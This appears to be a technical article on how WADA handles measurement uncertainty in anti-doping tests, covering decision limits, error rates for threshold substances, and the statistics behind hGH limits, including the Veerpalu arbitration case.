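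A study of blood alcohol shows more clearly how much the choice of method matters. *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty results calculated by two different methods* applied two recognised guides to two years of data from one emergency laboratory. The Nordtest guide, which WADA lists among its references, combines scatter of 5.43% with a bias term of 4.38%, giving an uncertainty of 6.97%. The ISO guide includes the scatter and the uncertainty of the calibrator but leaves out the observed bias, giving 5.47% for low concentrations. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but at the legal limit for drivers, 50 milligrams per decilitre, the margin is 7.0 milligrams per decilitre under the Nordtest guide and 5.5 under the ISO guide.

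### Comparing laboratories

When many laboratories measure the same urine, each one's bias shifts its result relative to the others. The standard deviation of all their results, called the reproducibility, therefore includes bias as well as scatter, and WADA lets a laboratory use it as its own u_c under certain conditions. The results must follow a normal curve after the organisers have removed outliers. The samples must be stable and uniform and must resemble real urine. The laboratory must have done well over a minimum number of rounds, and its own repeated results must vary less than results vary between laboratories. Even when these conditions are met, the method does not detect an error common to all the laboratories, such as one caused by a mislabelled reference material that they all bought, because a shared error does not widen the spread.

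Most of these comparisons come from WADA's external quality assessment scheme (EQAS). *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* (Meija and Barroso, 2023) describes how it works. Each year, laboratories receive three rounds of five samples that they know are tests, and five more samples disguised as athletes' samples. For threshold substances, the urine usually comes from people who have taken the drug, so it contains the bound form as well as the free one. An incomplete enzyme reaction therefore produces a low result, which would not happen with a control sample made by adding the free drug to clean urine.

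Under WADA's 2027 standard, a laboratory that reports two unrelated false adverse findings in the scheme within twelve months can be suspended or have its testing restricted.

A laboratory can also use the scheme to check its own estimate of uncertainty. WADA recommends a figure called the E_n number:

E_n = (x − x_a) / √(U(x)² + U(x_a)²)

The laboratory's result is x, the assigned value is x_a, and each U is an expanded uncertainty. If the laboratory's uncertainty estimate is right and U is two standard deviations, half of all E_n values should be smaller than about 0.34 in size, and only about one in twenty should exceed 1. A laboratory whose typical value is close to 1 has therefore seriously underestimated its uncertainty. Taken literally, WADA's advice would mislead, because it says that sizes close to 1 fit the estimate, that sizes repeatedly well below 1 suggest it is too large, and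 that sizes repeatedly above 1 suggest it is too small.

Van Eenoo and colleagues use a better test. They plot the laboratory's past deviations against the limit implied by its uncertainty estimate, which was 18.5% for the cannabis metabolite. The estimate is too small if most deviations are close to the limit, and too large if all of them are well within it. They expect 95% of results to fall within the limit, but 90% would be more accurate, because they use a factor of 1.64 and deviations can be positive or negative.

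The direction of the deviations matters as well as their size. *Methylation of phase II metabolites of endogenous anabolic androgenic steroids* tested a new method on eight EQAS samples. The average deviation from the assigned values was 4.7% for testosterone and 8.2% for epitestosterone, a closely related steroid, and no result exceeded the paper's 20% limit. But all eight epitestosterone results were too low. With an unbiased method, all eight would fall on the same side less than 1% of the time.

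### How WADA sets the maximum

WADA sets u_c_Max from past EQAS rounds using a robust estimate of the standard deviation, meaning one that a few outliers barely affect, and aims for a value that laboratories can reasonably expect to meet. If a new threshold substance has no EQAS data yet, WADA assigns a maximum by another method, which it does not specify, and its expert group on laboratories must approve the figure. Once results come in, WADA may revise the maximum to match what laboratories achieve.

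WADA calls its maximum permitted uncertainties conservative because EQAS results indicate that laboratories can do better. Meija and Barroso report that the first round of 2023 produced 1,350 quantitative results, none with a z-score of 3 or more in either direction. The z-score is the distance between a laboratory's result and the reference value, in standard deviations, and WADA based that standard deviation on the maximum permitted uncertainty, not on the spread it observed. Assuming normal and independent errors, if the true spread had been as large as the maximum, about 3.6 results should have reached 3, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 40. The laboratories were probably more precise than the rules require. It is harder to say how much more precise they were for any one drug, because the count includes all the quantitative results in the round, not just those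 for threshold substances.

Meija and Barroso see the absence of failures as a reason to change the scoring, because a test that nobody fails cannot show which laboratories have a problem. Their new model splits each result into the consensus value for the sample, the laboratory's bias, measurement error and, where it applies, rounding. It estimates these from all laboratories and samples together. For one steroid in the 2023 round, the model found significant bias at four laboratories, only two of which the conventional analysis had flagged. In *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA*, Meija, Possolo and colleagues (2024) argue for replacing the generic statistics with this kind of model.

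The review article *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) describes how WADA uses uncertainty both to set decision limits and to judge each laboratory's performance over time and against other laboratories. If the maximum permitted uncertainty is set too high, the decision limit rises and every z-score shrinks, so the scheme is less likely to detect a laboratory whose measurements have drifted.

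### Should a more precise laboratory have a lower limit?

The common limit reduces sensitivity, as *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* notes of high limits in general. A laboratory that measures salbutamol with an uncertainty of 5%, about what the 2022 validation achieved, could report anything above 1.08 µg/mL if it used its own limit. It would then report an athlete whose urine truly contains 1.15 µg/mL about 91% of the time (with a standard deviation of 0.05), compared with about 12% under the common limit of 1.20 µg/mL.

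The common limit has the advantage of treating equal readings equally, but athletes with the same urine still have somewhat different chances of being reported, depending on the laboratory. A laboratory at the permitted maximum uncertainty of 10% would report the athlete at 1.15 about 27% of the time, more than twice as often as the precise laboratory, because its readings scatter more.

A stronger argument is that individual limits would depend on a number that athletes could hardly check. The blood alcohol study shows that one laboratory can defend two different uncertainties from the same data, and under individual limits, the choice between them could decide a case. Under WADA's 2027 standard, laboratories also do not have to meet outside demands for their EQAS data. If a procedure is within a laboratory's accreditation, the laboratory does not have to produce its validation documents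 in support of a result. An individual limit would therefore rest on records that the accused athlete has no right to see, which would make it hard to justify.

WADA could regain some of the lost sensitivity and keep a common limit by lowering the maximum permitted uncertainty for every laboratory. A maximum of 5% for salbutamol would lower the decision limit to 1.10. Laboratories that could not reach 5% would have to improve their methods or stop reporting the drug. Athletes would also lose some protection against errors missing from every uncertainty estimate, such as an error in a reference material that all laboratories use. Whether 5% is realistic depends on the spread of EQAS results for salbutamol alone, which cannot be determined from the pooled 2023 figure.

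## How often does the rule accuse wrongly, and how often does it miss?

WADA describes any result above the decision limit as exceeding the threshold with at least 95% statistical confidence. An athlete exactly at the threshold therefore has at most a 5% chance of being reported, but more than 5% of reported athletes could still have been within the rules. To estimate an athlete's true concentration from the reading, a disciplinary panel would also need to know how common each concentration is among the athletes tested.

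Here, a false report is a report on an athlete whose true concentration is at or below the threshold, and a missed case is an athlete above the threshold whom the laboratory does not report. Both terms concern only measurement. An athlete who swallowed a contaminated pill may be blameless, but the report is not false if the true concentration of the drug in their urine was above the threshold.

### False reports at the threshold

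The table shows the chance of a false report for an athlete whose true level is exactly at the threshold. It assumes that the laboratory has the maximum permitted uncertainty and that its errors are normally distributed, with no bias. The last column also accounts for readings being truncated.

| Substance | Guard band in standard deviations | Chance of a reading above the limit | Chance of a report after truncation |
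|---|---|---|---|
| Formoterol | 1.67 | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Cathine | 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Morphine | 2.0 | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Carboxy-THC | 2.0 | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Salbutamol | 2.0 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Ephedrine, methylephedrine | 2.0 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Pseudoephedrine | 2.67 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Only formoterol comes close to the nominal 5%. An athlete at the formoterol threshold is about twelve times as likely to have a reading above the limit as one at the pseudoephedrine threshold. The difference comes from the rounding of the limits, not from pharmacology.

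Most laboratories should do better than the table shows, because WADA's maximum uncertainties are conservative. In WADA's ephedrine example, the laboratory's uncertainty is 3.6%, or 0.36 µg/mL at the threshold of 10.0 µg/mL. The guard band of 1.0 µg/mL is therefore 2.8 standard deviations wide, and the chance that a sample at the threshold reads above the limit falls to about 0.3%. Truncation lowers it to about 0.1%.

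An undetected upward bias makes a wrongful accusation more likely. Suppose a laboratory's readings scatter as widely as WADA allows and are also 5% too high. An athlete at the salbutamol threshold would then have a 6.7% chance of a reading above the limit, and one at the formoterol threshold a 9.1% chance. The error rate passes 5% once the bias exceeds about 3.5% for salbutamol, where rounding gives the limit extra room, but only about 0.3% for formoterol.

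Athletes with concentrated urine get extra protection from a false report, because WADA adds 0.002 to the specific gravity before it adjusts the limit. Suppose an athlete's urine would contain 150 ng/mL of carboxy-THC at the reference gravity of 1.020. At 1.022 it would contain 165 ng/mL, and the adjusted limit would be 216 ng/mL. With an uncertainty of 10%, the limit is 3.1 standard deviations above the true concentration, so the chance of a false report is about 1 in 1,000.

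All these figures are for a single test. If an athlete gave ten samples, each exactly at the salbutamol threshold, the chance of at least one reading above the limit would be about 21%, provided the errors were independent. Few athletes can be in that position, since their concentration would have to be at the threshold every time.

### What the guard band costs in missed cases

To find the chance of a report at other concentrations, let c be the true concentration and r the laboratory's relative uncertainty. The standard deviation is then r × c, and the chance of a reading above the decision limit is

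R(c) = 1 − Φ[(DL − c) / (r × c)]

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. For salbutamol at a true 1.10 µg/mL and an uncertainty of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.11. The limit of 1.20 is 0.91 standard deviations higher, so 18% of readings exceed it.

The next table gives this chance at five concentrations under the present limit, both for a laboratory with the maximum permitted measurement uncertainty and for one twice as precise. The last column shows what the chance would be with no guard band, if the laboratory reported every reading above 1.00.

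| True salbutamol (µg/mL) | Limit 1.20, uncertainty 10% | Limit 1.20, uncertainty 5% | Limit 1.00, uncertainty 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00003% | practically 0 | 0.6% |
| 1.00 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 50% |
| 1.10 | 18% | 3% | 82% |
| 1.20 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 1.40 | 92% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Truncation slightly lowers the figures for the present limit, for example from 50% to 47% at 1.20. The figure at 0.80 is far below the 3 in 100,000 calculated earlier with a fixed standard deviation of 0.10, because the standard deviation here shrinks with the concentration, to 0.08.

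An athlete 10% over the threshold will therefore usually go unreported, and one 20% over will go unreported about half the time. For a 95% chance of a report, the true concentration has to be about 1.44 µg/mL, or 44% above the threshold. For ephedrine it has to be 12.0 µg/mL (20% above), for formoterol 66 ng/mL (66% above), and for morphine 1.73 µg/mL (73% above). Detection is weakest for formoterol and morphine because their permitted uncertainty is the largest. Formoterol also has the weakest protection against false reports, since rounding hardly widens its guard band.

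When an athlete's true value lies between the threshold and the decision limit, a more precise laboratory is again less likely to report the athlete, because its readings scatter less and so exceed the limit less often. Greater precision improves detection only when the true value is above the limit.

The number of cases a guard band causes laboratories to miss depends on how many athletes are just over the threshold. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that true salbutamol concentrations are spread evenly from 0.50 to 1.50 µg/mL and that every laboratory has an uncertainty of 10%. Without a guard band, laboratories would report about 7% of the athletes at or below the threshold and miss about 9% of those above it. With a guard band that puts the limit at 1.20 µg/mL, they would report 0.13% of the athletes at or below the threshold and miss 42% of those above it.

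Target testing, which WADA advises considering after a reading between the threshold and the limit, can catch some of these cases. If an athlete's true concentration is 1.10 in each of five samples, the chance of at least one reading above 1.20 is 63%, again assuming independent errors. In practice the concentration will differ between samples, so this figure is only a rough guide to what repeated tests can detect.

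### How many reported athletes are below the threshold?

If f(c) describes how common each true concentration is among the samples tested, the share of reports that are false is

∫₀ᵀ f(c) R(c) dc ÷ ∫₀^∞ f(c) R(c) dc

The numerator counts reports on athletes at or below the threshold, and the denominator counts all reports. The laboratory controls R(c) through its precision and the decision limit, but f(c) depends on what athletes take and when.

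The share of reports that are false depends on the athletes' true concentrations, as two invented populations show. In the first, 1,000 athletes are exactly at the salbutamol threshold and 10 have a true concentration of 1.40. With an uncertainty of 10%, about 23 of the 1,000 and about 9 of the 10 will have readings above the limit. Roughly 70% of the reports are then false, although the error rate at the threshold is only 2.3%. In the second population, the 1,000 athletes are at 0.80 instead. The expected number of false reports falls to 0.0003, while about 9 of the 10 athletes at 1.40 are still reported. Almost every report is then correct, although the laboratory and the limit are the same.

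For athletes on ordinary asthma treatment, the second population is probably the better guide. *Medical and pharmacological approach to adjust the salbutamol anti-doping policy in athletes* measured salbutamol in urine after hard cycling and doses that followed clinical guidelines. The highest concentration was 510 ng/mL, about half the threshold. At that level, measurement error has practically no chance of producing a reading above 1,200. The study's evidence is not enough to support its conclusion that WADA could lower the threshold, because the threshold is based on a daily dose eight times the total dose in the study, and athletes are allowed to take far more than the participants did. Anyone who uses the full allowance before a test could be much closer to 1,000, or above it if their body handles the drug unusually, and the guard band would then give them only limited protection.

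WADA's wording about 95% confidence does hold if every true concentration was equally likely before the test. On that assumption, a salbutamol reading of exactly 1.20, with an uncertainty of 10%, has about a 1.8% chance of coming from a concentration at or below 1.00. A formoterol reading of exactly 50.0, with an uncertainty of 15%, has about a 3.6% chance of coming from a concentration at or below its threshold. But nobody has reason to think that concentrations are spread so evenly, and to know the odds in a particular case, a panel would have to look at other evidence, such as the athlete's prescription and earlier samples.

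### Subtracting the uncertainty twice

An athlete whose reading is just above the limit may argue that the case should be dropped because the laboratory's error range extends below the limit. As explained above, this would count the uncertainty twice. The objection does not apply to WADA's ephedrine example in the 2019 edition, a reading of 12.2 ± 0.88 µg/mL, because the whole range is above the limit of 11 µg/mL.

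Accepting the athlete's argument would change the test drastically. For salbutamol at an uncertainty of 10%, the lower end of the usual two-sided range is 20% below the reading, so it would stay above 1.20 only if the reading exceeded 1.50. An athlete at the threshold would then have about a 3 in 10 million chance of being falsely reported. But laboratories would report an athlete with a true concentration of 1.40 only 24% of the time, compared with 92% now, and a 95% chance of detection would require a concentration 80% above the threshold. A rule this cautious could be defended on its merits, but it would be a new standard of proof rather than a correction of the existing one.

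WADA says that a one-sided comparison with the threshold, using the uncertainty of the result, will confirm a finding. This is not always true for a laboratory with the maximum permitted uncertainty, which at first sight favours the athlete. A formoterol reading of 50.1 with an uncertainty of 15% has a standard deviation of 7.5, and subtracting 1.645 times that leaves 37.7, which is below the threshold of 40.0. A morphine reading of 1.31 also fails, by a smaller amount.

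The finding still stands, because the comparison should use the standard deviation at the threshold. We need to know how often an athlete at 40.0 would produce a reading as high as 50.1, and that athlete's readings have a standard deviation of 6.0, not 7.5. The reading therefore needs to exceed 49.9, which 50.1 does. WADA already requires laboratories to report their uncertainty near the threshold, so the right figure is available to both sides.

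### Other ways to treat a doubtful reading

Every industry that tests products against a limit has to decide how to treat readings close to it. Eurachem and CITAC, which advise analytical chemists, adapted their guidance on this from a standard for mechanical engineers. Their guidance centers on a decision rule, which is an agreement made in advance on how a reading and its uncertainty lead to a verdict.

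The simplest rule compares the reading directly with the limit. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from UKAS, the body that accredits British laboratories, calls this simple acceptance. An item whose true value is exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of passing. UKAS allows the rule only with a cap on the uncertainty. For example, a vehicle passes if it weighs less than 2,200 kg on a scale whose expanded uncertainty is at most 100 kg. UKAS regards a verdict without such a cap as worthless, because nobody can tell how often it will be wrong.

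Guarded acceptance puts a margin on the safe side of the limit, so that doubtful items fail. One of UKAS's examples, taken from the international guide JCGM 106, is a metal container that must withstand a pressure of 490 kilopascals. A measured bursting strength of 509.7, with a standard deviation of 8.6, gives a 99% probability that the container is strong enough, and it passes. At a measured 495.2 the probability is only 73%. The container fails under a rule that demands 95%, even though the measurement is above the requirement. (These probabilities also treat all true values as equally likely beforehand.)

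WADA uses the opposite rule, guarded rejection, under which doubtful samples pass. If it used guarded acceptance for salbutamol with the same 5% allowance, laboratories would clear only readings up to about 0.83 µg/mL. An athlete with a true concentration of 0.80, well within the rules, would fail about 35% of the time. That error rate would be intolerable for a test that can end a career, but it may be reasonable for a pressure vessel, where a wrong pass can kill someone. The margin should guard against whichever error does more harm, and that error may be different for AI models than for sport.

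A rule can also have a third outcome, such as a new test. In another of UKAS's examples, the pressure may not exceed 120 kilopascals. Readings up to 120 pass, readings above 130 fail, and anything between leads to a new test. WADA's arrangement is similar, except that the laboratory reports the intermediate result as negative and someone else decides whether to test the athlete again. When a negative result falls between the threshold and the limit, the laboratory could not prove a violation, but the athlete may still have broken the rules.

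The choice of 5% is also a convention. For drug residues in food and animals, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 August 2002 implementing Council Directive 96/23/EC* (2002) capped the chance of wrongly declaring a sample non-compliant at 1% for the most strictly controlled group, which included anabolic substances, and at 5% for everything else. The Commission has since removed the articles that set these limits, but they show that a regulator can demand stronger proof for some substances than for others. WADA does so for certain hormones, where the standard can be as high as 99.99%.

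Applying the 1% rate to WADA's formula means replacing 1.645 with 2.33. After rounding up, the salbutamol limit would rise from 1.20 to 1.30 µg/mL, the ephedrine limit from 11.0 to 12.0 µg/mL, and the formoterol limit from 50.0 to 54.0 ng/mL. The pseudoephedrine limit would stay at 170 µg/mL because it was already rounded up far enough to meet the stricter rate.

### What the public can know about the error rates

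*Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* argues that WADA has left the error rates of its tests unknown, mainly for substances without a threshold. It argues for a clear limit for every drug, even if a few real dopers escape as a result.

One of its cases shows what can happen when a laboratory has discretion. The German biathlete Evi Sachenbacher-Stehle tested positive for a tiny amount of the stimulant methylhexanamine at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and initially received a two-year ban. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the laboratory, later wrote that he would not normally have pursued such a low level, but that the laboratory needed some positive results. Any published limit would have taken that choice away from him.

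The European residue rules show that such a limit is technically possible. For substances with no permitted level, they defined the decision limit as the lowest concentration at which a method could establish, with 99% or 95% certainty, that the substance was present. This would give the critics an error rate they could check. Laboratories' limits would still differ, because a more sensitive method would have a lower limit, so WADA would still need a common reporting level to treat athletes equally.

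A limit would also not prevent mistakes that occur outside the measurement. The same critique describes the German runner Benedikt Karus, who received a four-year ban for EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. According to the critique, much or all of the EPO that the Cologne laboratory detected in his sample had leaked from neighbouring control samples during the analysis, and a Tokyo laboratory using a different method found none. The error rates calculated here exclude such mistakes, so the true rate of false reports must be higher than the formula implies, but we cannot use the formula to calculate how much higher.

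The charge of secrecy is weaker for the eight threshold substances. WADA publishes the threshold, decision limit and maximum uncertainty for each, and anyone with a table of the normal curve can derive the error rates from them. WADA (2018) also published a statement on the salbutamol limit, with sections on the history of the threshold, a controlled study of how the body excretes the drug, and measurement uncertainty. That statement came four years before the critique, but it covers much of what the critics ask for, though only for salbutamol.

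The technical document's table of limits does not show the chance of detecting an athlete at a given concentration, or how concentrations are distributed among the athletes tested. A count of readings by concentration for each threshold substance, including those between the threshold and the limit, would let outsiders estimate f(c) and hence the share of reports that are false. It would also show how many athletes go unreported because of the guard band. The critique cites a survey that put the prevalence of doping in elite sport at 30% or more, while laboratories catch only a few of those athletes. A margin of 10% to 30% on eight substances can explain very little of that gap, because most substances on the Prohibited List have no guard band.

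## How are limits set for hormones that the body makes itself?

WADA bans synthetic human growth hormone (hGH) in any amount, so no permitted concentration can serve as a threshold. But every athlete's blood contains natural growth hormone, so a limit for hGH has to separate doping from natural differences between people.

Statisticians set such a limit by collecting readings from a reference population of many athletes presumed to be clean, then choosing a value that hardly any clean athlete would exceed. For hGH, WADA aims for a specificity of 99.99%, or at most one false finding in 10,000 tests of clean athletes. The limit needs no separate guard band for the laboratory's measurement uncertainty, because the reference readings already contain errors of the same kind.

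### A ratio instead of a concentration

The pituitary gland at the base of the brain releases human growth hormone (hGH) in bursts. There are around ten bursts a day, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), one of three awards that tested the hGH limits. The concentration can be 500 times as high during a burst as between bursts, so a high concentration is no evidence of an injection.

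The mixture of hormone molecules is more informative. The pituitary makes several forms, called isoforms, and the most common has a mass of 22 kilodaltons. Synthetic hGH consists only of this form. According to the review *Growth hormone*, an injection adds more of the 22-kilodalton form and suppresses the body's own output, so the other forms stay low for about 24 hours. The test can detect an injection for only 12 to 36 hours afterward.

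Laboratories measure the 22-kilodalton form of growth hormone with one assay ("rec", for recombinant) and the whole mixture of forms that the pituitary releases with another ("pit"), then divide the first result by the second. *Statistical analysis of the hGH recombinant and pituitary ratios* (Naud, Julien and Ayotte) reports the ratios that Canada's anti-doping laboratory measured in routine samples. The median for men was 0.55 with one commercial kit and 0.63 with another. The two kits use different antibodies, so they need different limits. In 2010 WADA set the limits for men at 1.81 for Kit 1 and 1.68 for Kit 2.

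Under the 2010 guidelines, both ratios had to exceed their limits in the A sample, and again in the B sample if the laboratory analysed it. This protects athletes against a faulty reading on one kit. But both kits measure the same blood, so an athlete whose natural ratio is unusually high will tend to have a high reading on both. The probability of a false finding on both is therefore higher than the one in 100 million it would be if the kits erred independently.

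### Estimating the one-in-10,000 point

WADA also approves a second test for hGH. WADA's *Guidelines for hGH Biomarkers Test* (2016) describe how laboratories measure two proteins that respond to growth hormone: IGF-I, a growth factor, and P-III-NP, a fragment released when the body makes collagen. A formula with different coefficients for men and women combines them into one number, the GH-2000 score:

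score = β₀ + β₁ × log(IGF-I) + β₂ × log(P-III-NP) + β₃ / age

The age term is there because growth hormone activity peaks in early adulthood and then declines. Without it, young athletes would have higher scores and a greater risk of a false finding.

The score is a good example of how to estimate an extreme limit, because the statistics are relatively simple. Böhning, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Exact statistical calculation of the uncertainty term in the decision limits*, set out the method, which they developed largely at the University of Southampton. Clean athletes' scores follow a normal curve closely. If statisticians knew its mean μ and standard deviation σ, the limit c would be

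c = μ + 3.72σ

since only one value in 10,000 on a normal curve lies more than 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. In practice they have only a sample of n athletes, with mean x̄ and standard deviation s. The estimate x̄ + 3.72s will be too low about half the time, and clean athletes would then face a higher risk than WADA intends.

To prevent this, the method adds an allowance for the size of the sample. The variance of the estimated limit is approximately

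(σ² / n) × (1 + 3.72² / 2)

The 1 comes from error in the mean, and the second term, which equals 6.9, from error in the standard deviation. A slight misjudgement of the spread therefore matters much more than one of the average, because the formula multiplies it by 3.72. Taking the square root and multiplying by 1.65 gives an allowance that makes the limit high enough in about 95% of samples:

limit = x̄ + [3.72 + 1.65 × √((1 + 3.72² / 2) / n)] × s

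This formula relies on approximations that work poorly for small samples. Böhning and colleagues replace them with an exact calculation based on the noncentral t distribution, which accounts for the error in both x̄ and s. The table gives the approximate and exact multipliers of s, and its last column gives the average false-positive rate for the exact version.

| Athletes in the sample | Approximate multiplier | Exact multiplier | False positives per 10,000 clean tests |
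|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.80 | 8.97 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 5.19 | 6.22 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 4.38 | 4.51 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 4.18 | 4.25 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 3.82 | 3.83 | 0.67 |

With 1,000 athletes, the two versions agree, and the average rate is about one in 17,000. With 50 athletes, the limit has to be much higher to give the same assurance, so the test would miss more dopers.

Böhning and colleagues' figures for five and ten athletes do not support their claim that the exact method meets the target even for small samples. The method ensures that 95% of samples give a high enough limit. In the other 5% the limit is too low, and with five athletes it can be so low that the average rate is six times the target. This has no practical effect on the limits that WADA had adopted, which were based on at least 1,000 athletes.

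### Why the shape of the curve matters

The allowance covers only the error from sampling a limited number of athletes, and it relies on the scores following a normal curve out to the one-in-10,000 point. A sample of 1,000 athletes can hardly test that assumption, since only about one such sample in ten would include anyone beyond that point.

The isoform ratios are harder to model than the GH-2000 score because their distribution has a long right tail. Two common distributions with such a tail are the gamma and the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal distribution. The table compares both with a normal distribution for an invented population whose ratios have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

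| Curve | 95% of values are below | 99.99% of values are below |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.93 | 1.34 |
| Gamma | 0.96 | 1.64 |
| Lognormal | 0.97 | 1.90 |

The three curves nearly agree at the 95% point, and a few hundred readings might not be enough to show which is right. At the 99.99% point, the lognormal gives a limit 0.26 higher than the gamma, although both have the same mean and standard deviation. An athlete with a ratio of 1.75 would be positive under the gamma and negative under the lognormal.

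Statisticians could avoid choosing a curve by collecting enough data. To be 95% sure that the highest reading in a sample of n clean athletes lies above the 99.99th percentile, they need 0.9999ⁿ to be at most 0.05. That takes about 30,000 athletes for each kit and each sex. WADA had far fewer when it set the isoform limits.

### Veerpalu: a reliable test with unproven limits

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier, gave a blood sample on 29 January 2011. All four of his ratios exceeded the limits. The lowest was 2.00, for Kit 2 in the B sample, against a limit of 1.68. The parties disagreed about whether the exact value of that ratio was 1.96. The International Ski Federation's doping panel ruled against him that August, and he appealed to CAS.

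The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, dated 25 March 2013, overturned Veerpalu's ban. The federation had to prove the violation to the arbitrators' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard above the balance of probabilities but below proof beyond reasonable doubt. The arbitrators applied this standard to the decision limits as well as to the test.

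The arbitrators found the test itself reliable. They rejected Veerpalu's arguments about a "research only" label on the kits, a conflict of interest among the producers and the absence of a WADA technical document. The limits, which the panel called the core of the case, rested on three studies.

WADA calculated the limits from the first study, which used 300 samples from the 2009 athletics world championships and Germany's anti-doping agency. Many samples contained too little hormone for a usable ratio. African athletes tended to have higher ratios than Caucasian athletes, so WADA analysed the two groups separately and adopted the higher limit for everyone. This favoured athletes, but the limits then depended on only 45 African men for Kit 1 and 48 for Kit 2.

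Two later studies checked the limits using samples from routine doping tests. The next table shows how many men each study included and how well the two curves fitted the data. A small p-value is evidence against a curve, because data drawn from that curve would rarely fit it so badly.

| Study | Men, Kit 1 | Men, Kit 2 | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, 2009 | 154 | 165 | acceptable | acceptable |
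| First check, 2009–2010 | 711 | 38 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.53 |
| Second check, 2010–2011 | 1,297 | 352 | p < 0.01 | p = 0.243 |

WADA chose the lognormal distribution for the initial study because it gave the higher limits. The lognormal did not fit the later data, so WADA used the gamma distribution for both checks. The federation said the second check gave lower limits than the published ones, and took this as confirmation that the published limits were cautious.

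The panel was not convinced, for three reasons. First, it could not tell which samples WADA had excluded, or why. In the second check, WADA had excluded seven samples because they were suspicious, because hGH use had clearly affected them or because they had arrived in poor condition. Some exclusions are necessary, since the reference data come from doping tests and some of the athletes were probably doping. If their readings stay in, the limit rises and some dopers escape detection. But if analysts remove high readings merely because they look suspicious, they may remove those of clean athletes with naturally high ratios, and the limit will then be too low for others like them. The panel recommended that future studies document each exclusion and the reason for it.

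The second reason was sample size. The arbitrators doubted that anyone could estimate a 99.99% point from 45 or 48 men, and were especially concerned about Kit 2. When WADA published the limits in June 2010, it had usable Kit 2 readings from only 142 men.

The Southampton method gives an idea of how much sampling error could matter. Suppose that 50 clean men have lognormal ratios with a median of 0.60, and that the estimated 99.99% point, with no allowance for sampling error, is 1.68. Replacing the factor of 3.72 with the exact multiplier for 50 people would raise the limit to about 2.09, which is above Veerpalu's lowest ratio. Sampling error alone could therefore have been large enough to decide the case. This example is an illustration rather than a recalculation of WADA's limit. The award mentions "high tolerance margins", and the arbitrators complained that they had never received a full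 account of the calculations.

The third reason was the switch between curves. WADA's Barroso had stated in writing that the published limits came from the lognormal curve, and one of the federation's experts told the hearing that the larger set of routine samples also fitted it. The federation disclosed its use of the gamma curve only in December 2012, six months after the hearing. The panel did not think anyone had tried to mislead it, but it noted that the lognormal curve would apparently have given significantly higher limits in the later studies. It also reasoned that the true distribution in the population should stay the same, even if different samples fit different curves.

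WADA's statistics on this point were better than its explanation of them. A few dozen readings can rarely rule out any reasonable curve, so it is not surprising that the lognormal curve passed in the first study and failed once there were more data. It would make little sense to keep using a failed curve just for consistency. But the later studies could not simply confirm the first, because they had shown that its curve was wrong. WADA needed to explain which other curves it had tried and what limits they gave. It had not done so, and the federation had not shown that anyone outside had reviewed the calculations.

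Veerpalu also argued that the limits had not been validated on athletes known to have doped. The federation answered that giving elite athletes hGH for a study would be unethical. It pointed instead to 12 adverse findings in more than 10,000 tests. Four of those athletes had admitted using hGH, one had a therapeutic use exemption, and three had accepted the result without an appeal. Veerpalu objected that athletes may confess to get a shorter ban, or accept the result because they cannot afford to contest it.

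These figures still give some information about specificity. If nearly all the tested athletes were clean, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce about one of the 12 findings, and a rate of one in 1,000 would produce about ten. The admissions make the higher rate unlikely. But if the four remaining findings were all false, the specificity would be about 99.96%, so the figures cannot establish the 99.99% that WADA claimed.

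The arbitrators concluded that they could not reasonably exclude a negative result for Kit 2 in the B sample. A violation required all four ratios to exceed correct limits, so they overturned the ban. They wrote that many factors suggested that Veerpalu had used hGH, and they did not declare him innocent. They also did not find that the limits were necessarily wrong, and thought that new studies might confirm, lower or raise them. The federation had to pay 10,000 Swiss francs towards Veerpalu's costs.

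### New data and a higher limit for Kit 2

According to Naud and colleagues, all testing with the kits stopped after the award. WADA commissioned new analyses from statisticians at McGill University and a researcher at Paris Descartes University. The McGill report was ready in August 2013, and the two teams then combined their work in a peer-reviewed paper, *hGH isoform differential immunoassays applied to blood samples from athletes* (Hanley, Saarela and colleagues, 2014).

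The combined paper addressed each of the panel's complaints. It used 21,943 samples from 2009 to 2013, including 10,155 from men for Kit 1 and 5,092 from men for Kit 2. It reported excluding nine athletes who had admitted using hGH or accepted their sanctions. The teams kept other suspicious readings, including those of three men who were contesting their findings. Keeping them could only raise the limits, and higher limits favour athletes. According to Naud and colleagues, the new model also accounted for how the ratio varies with the hormone concentrations.

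In its 2014 guidelines WADA left the limit for men at 1.81 for Kit 1 and raised it from 1.68 to 1.87 for Kit 2. The exact agreement for Kit 1 must be partly luck, since the two calculations used different data and models. The panel had been right to worry about the old Kit 2 limit, which was about 10% lower than the new one and was based on less data than the Kit 1 limit.

The higher limit would not have helped Veerpalu, whose four ratios all exceed the 2014 limits. He won because the federation could not prove in 2013 what the new study supported a year later. That was a fair result under the burden of proof, even if he did use hGH.

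The Canadian laboratory checked the limits against its own data. It kept 3,511 samples with measurable amounts of hormone and divided them into four groups by sex and kit. No single type of curve fitted all four, so Naud and colleagues used the best-fitting type for each group. They then generated 1,000 artificial data sets from each curve to see how much the estimated limit varied.

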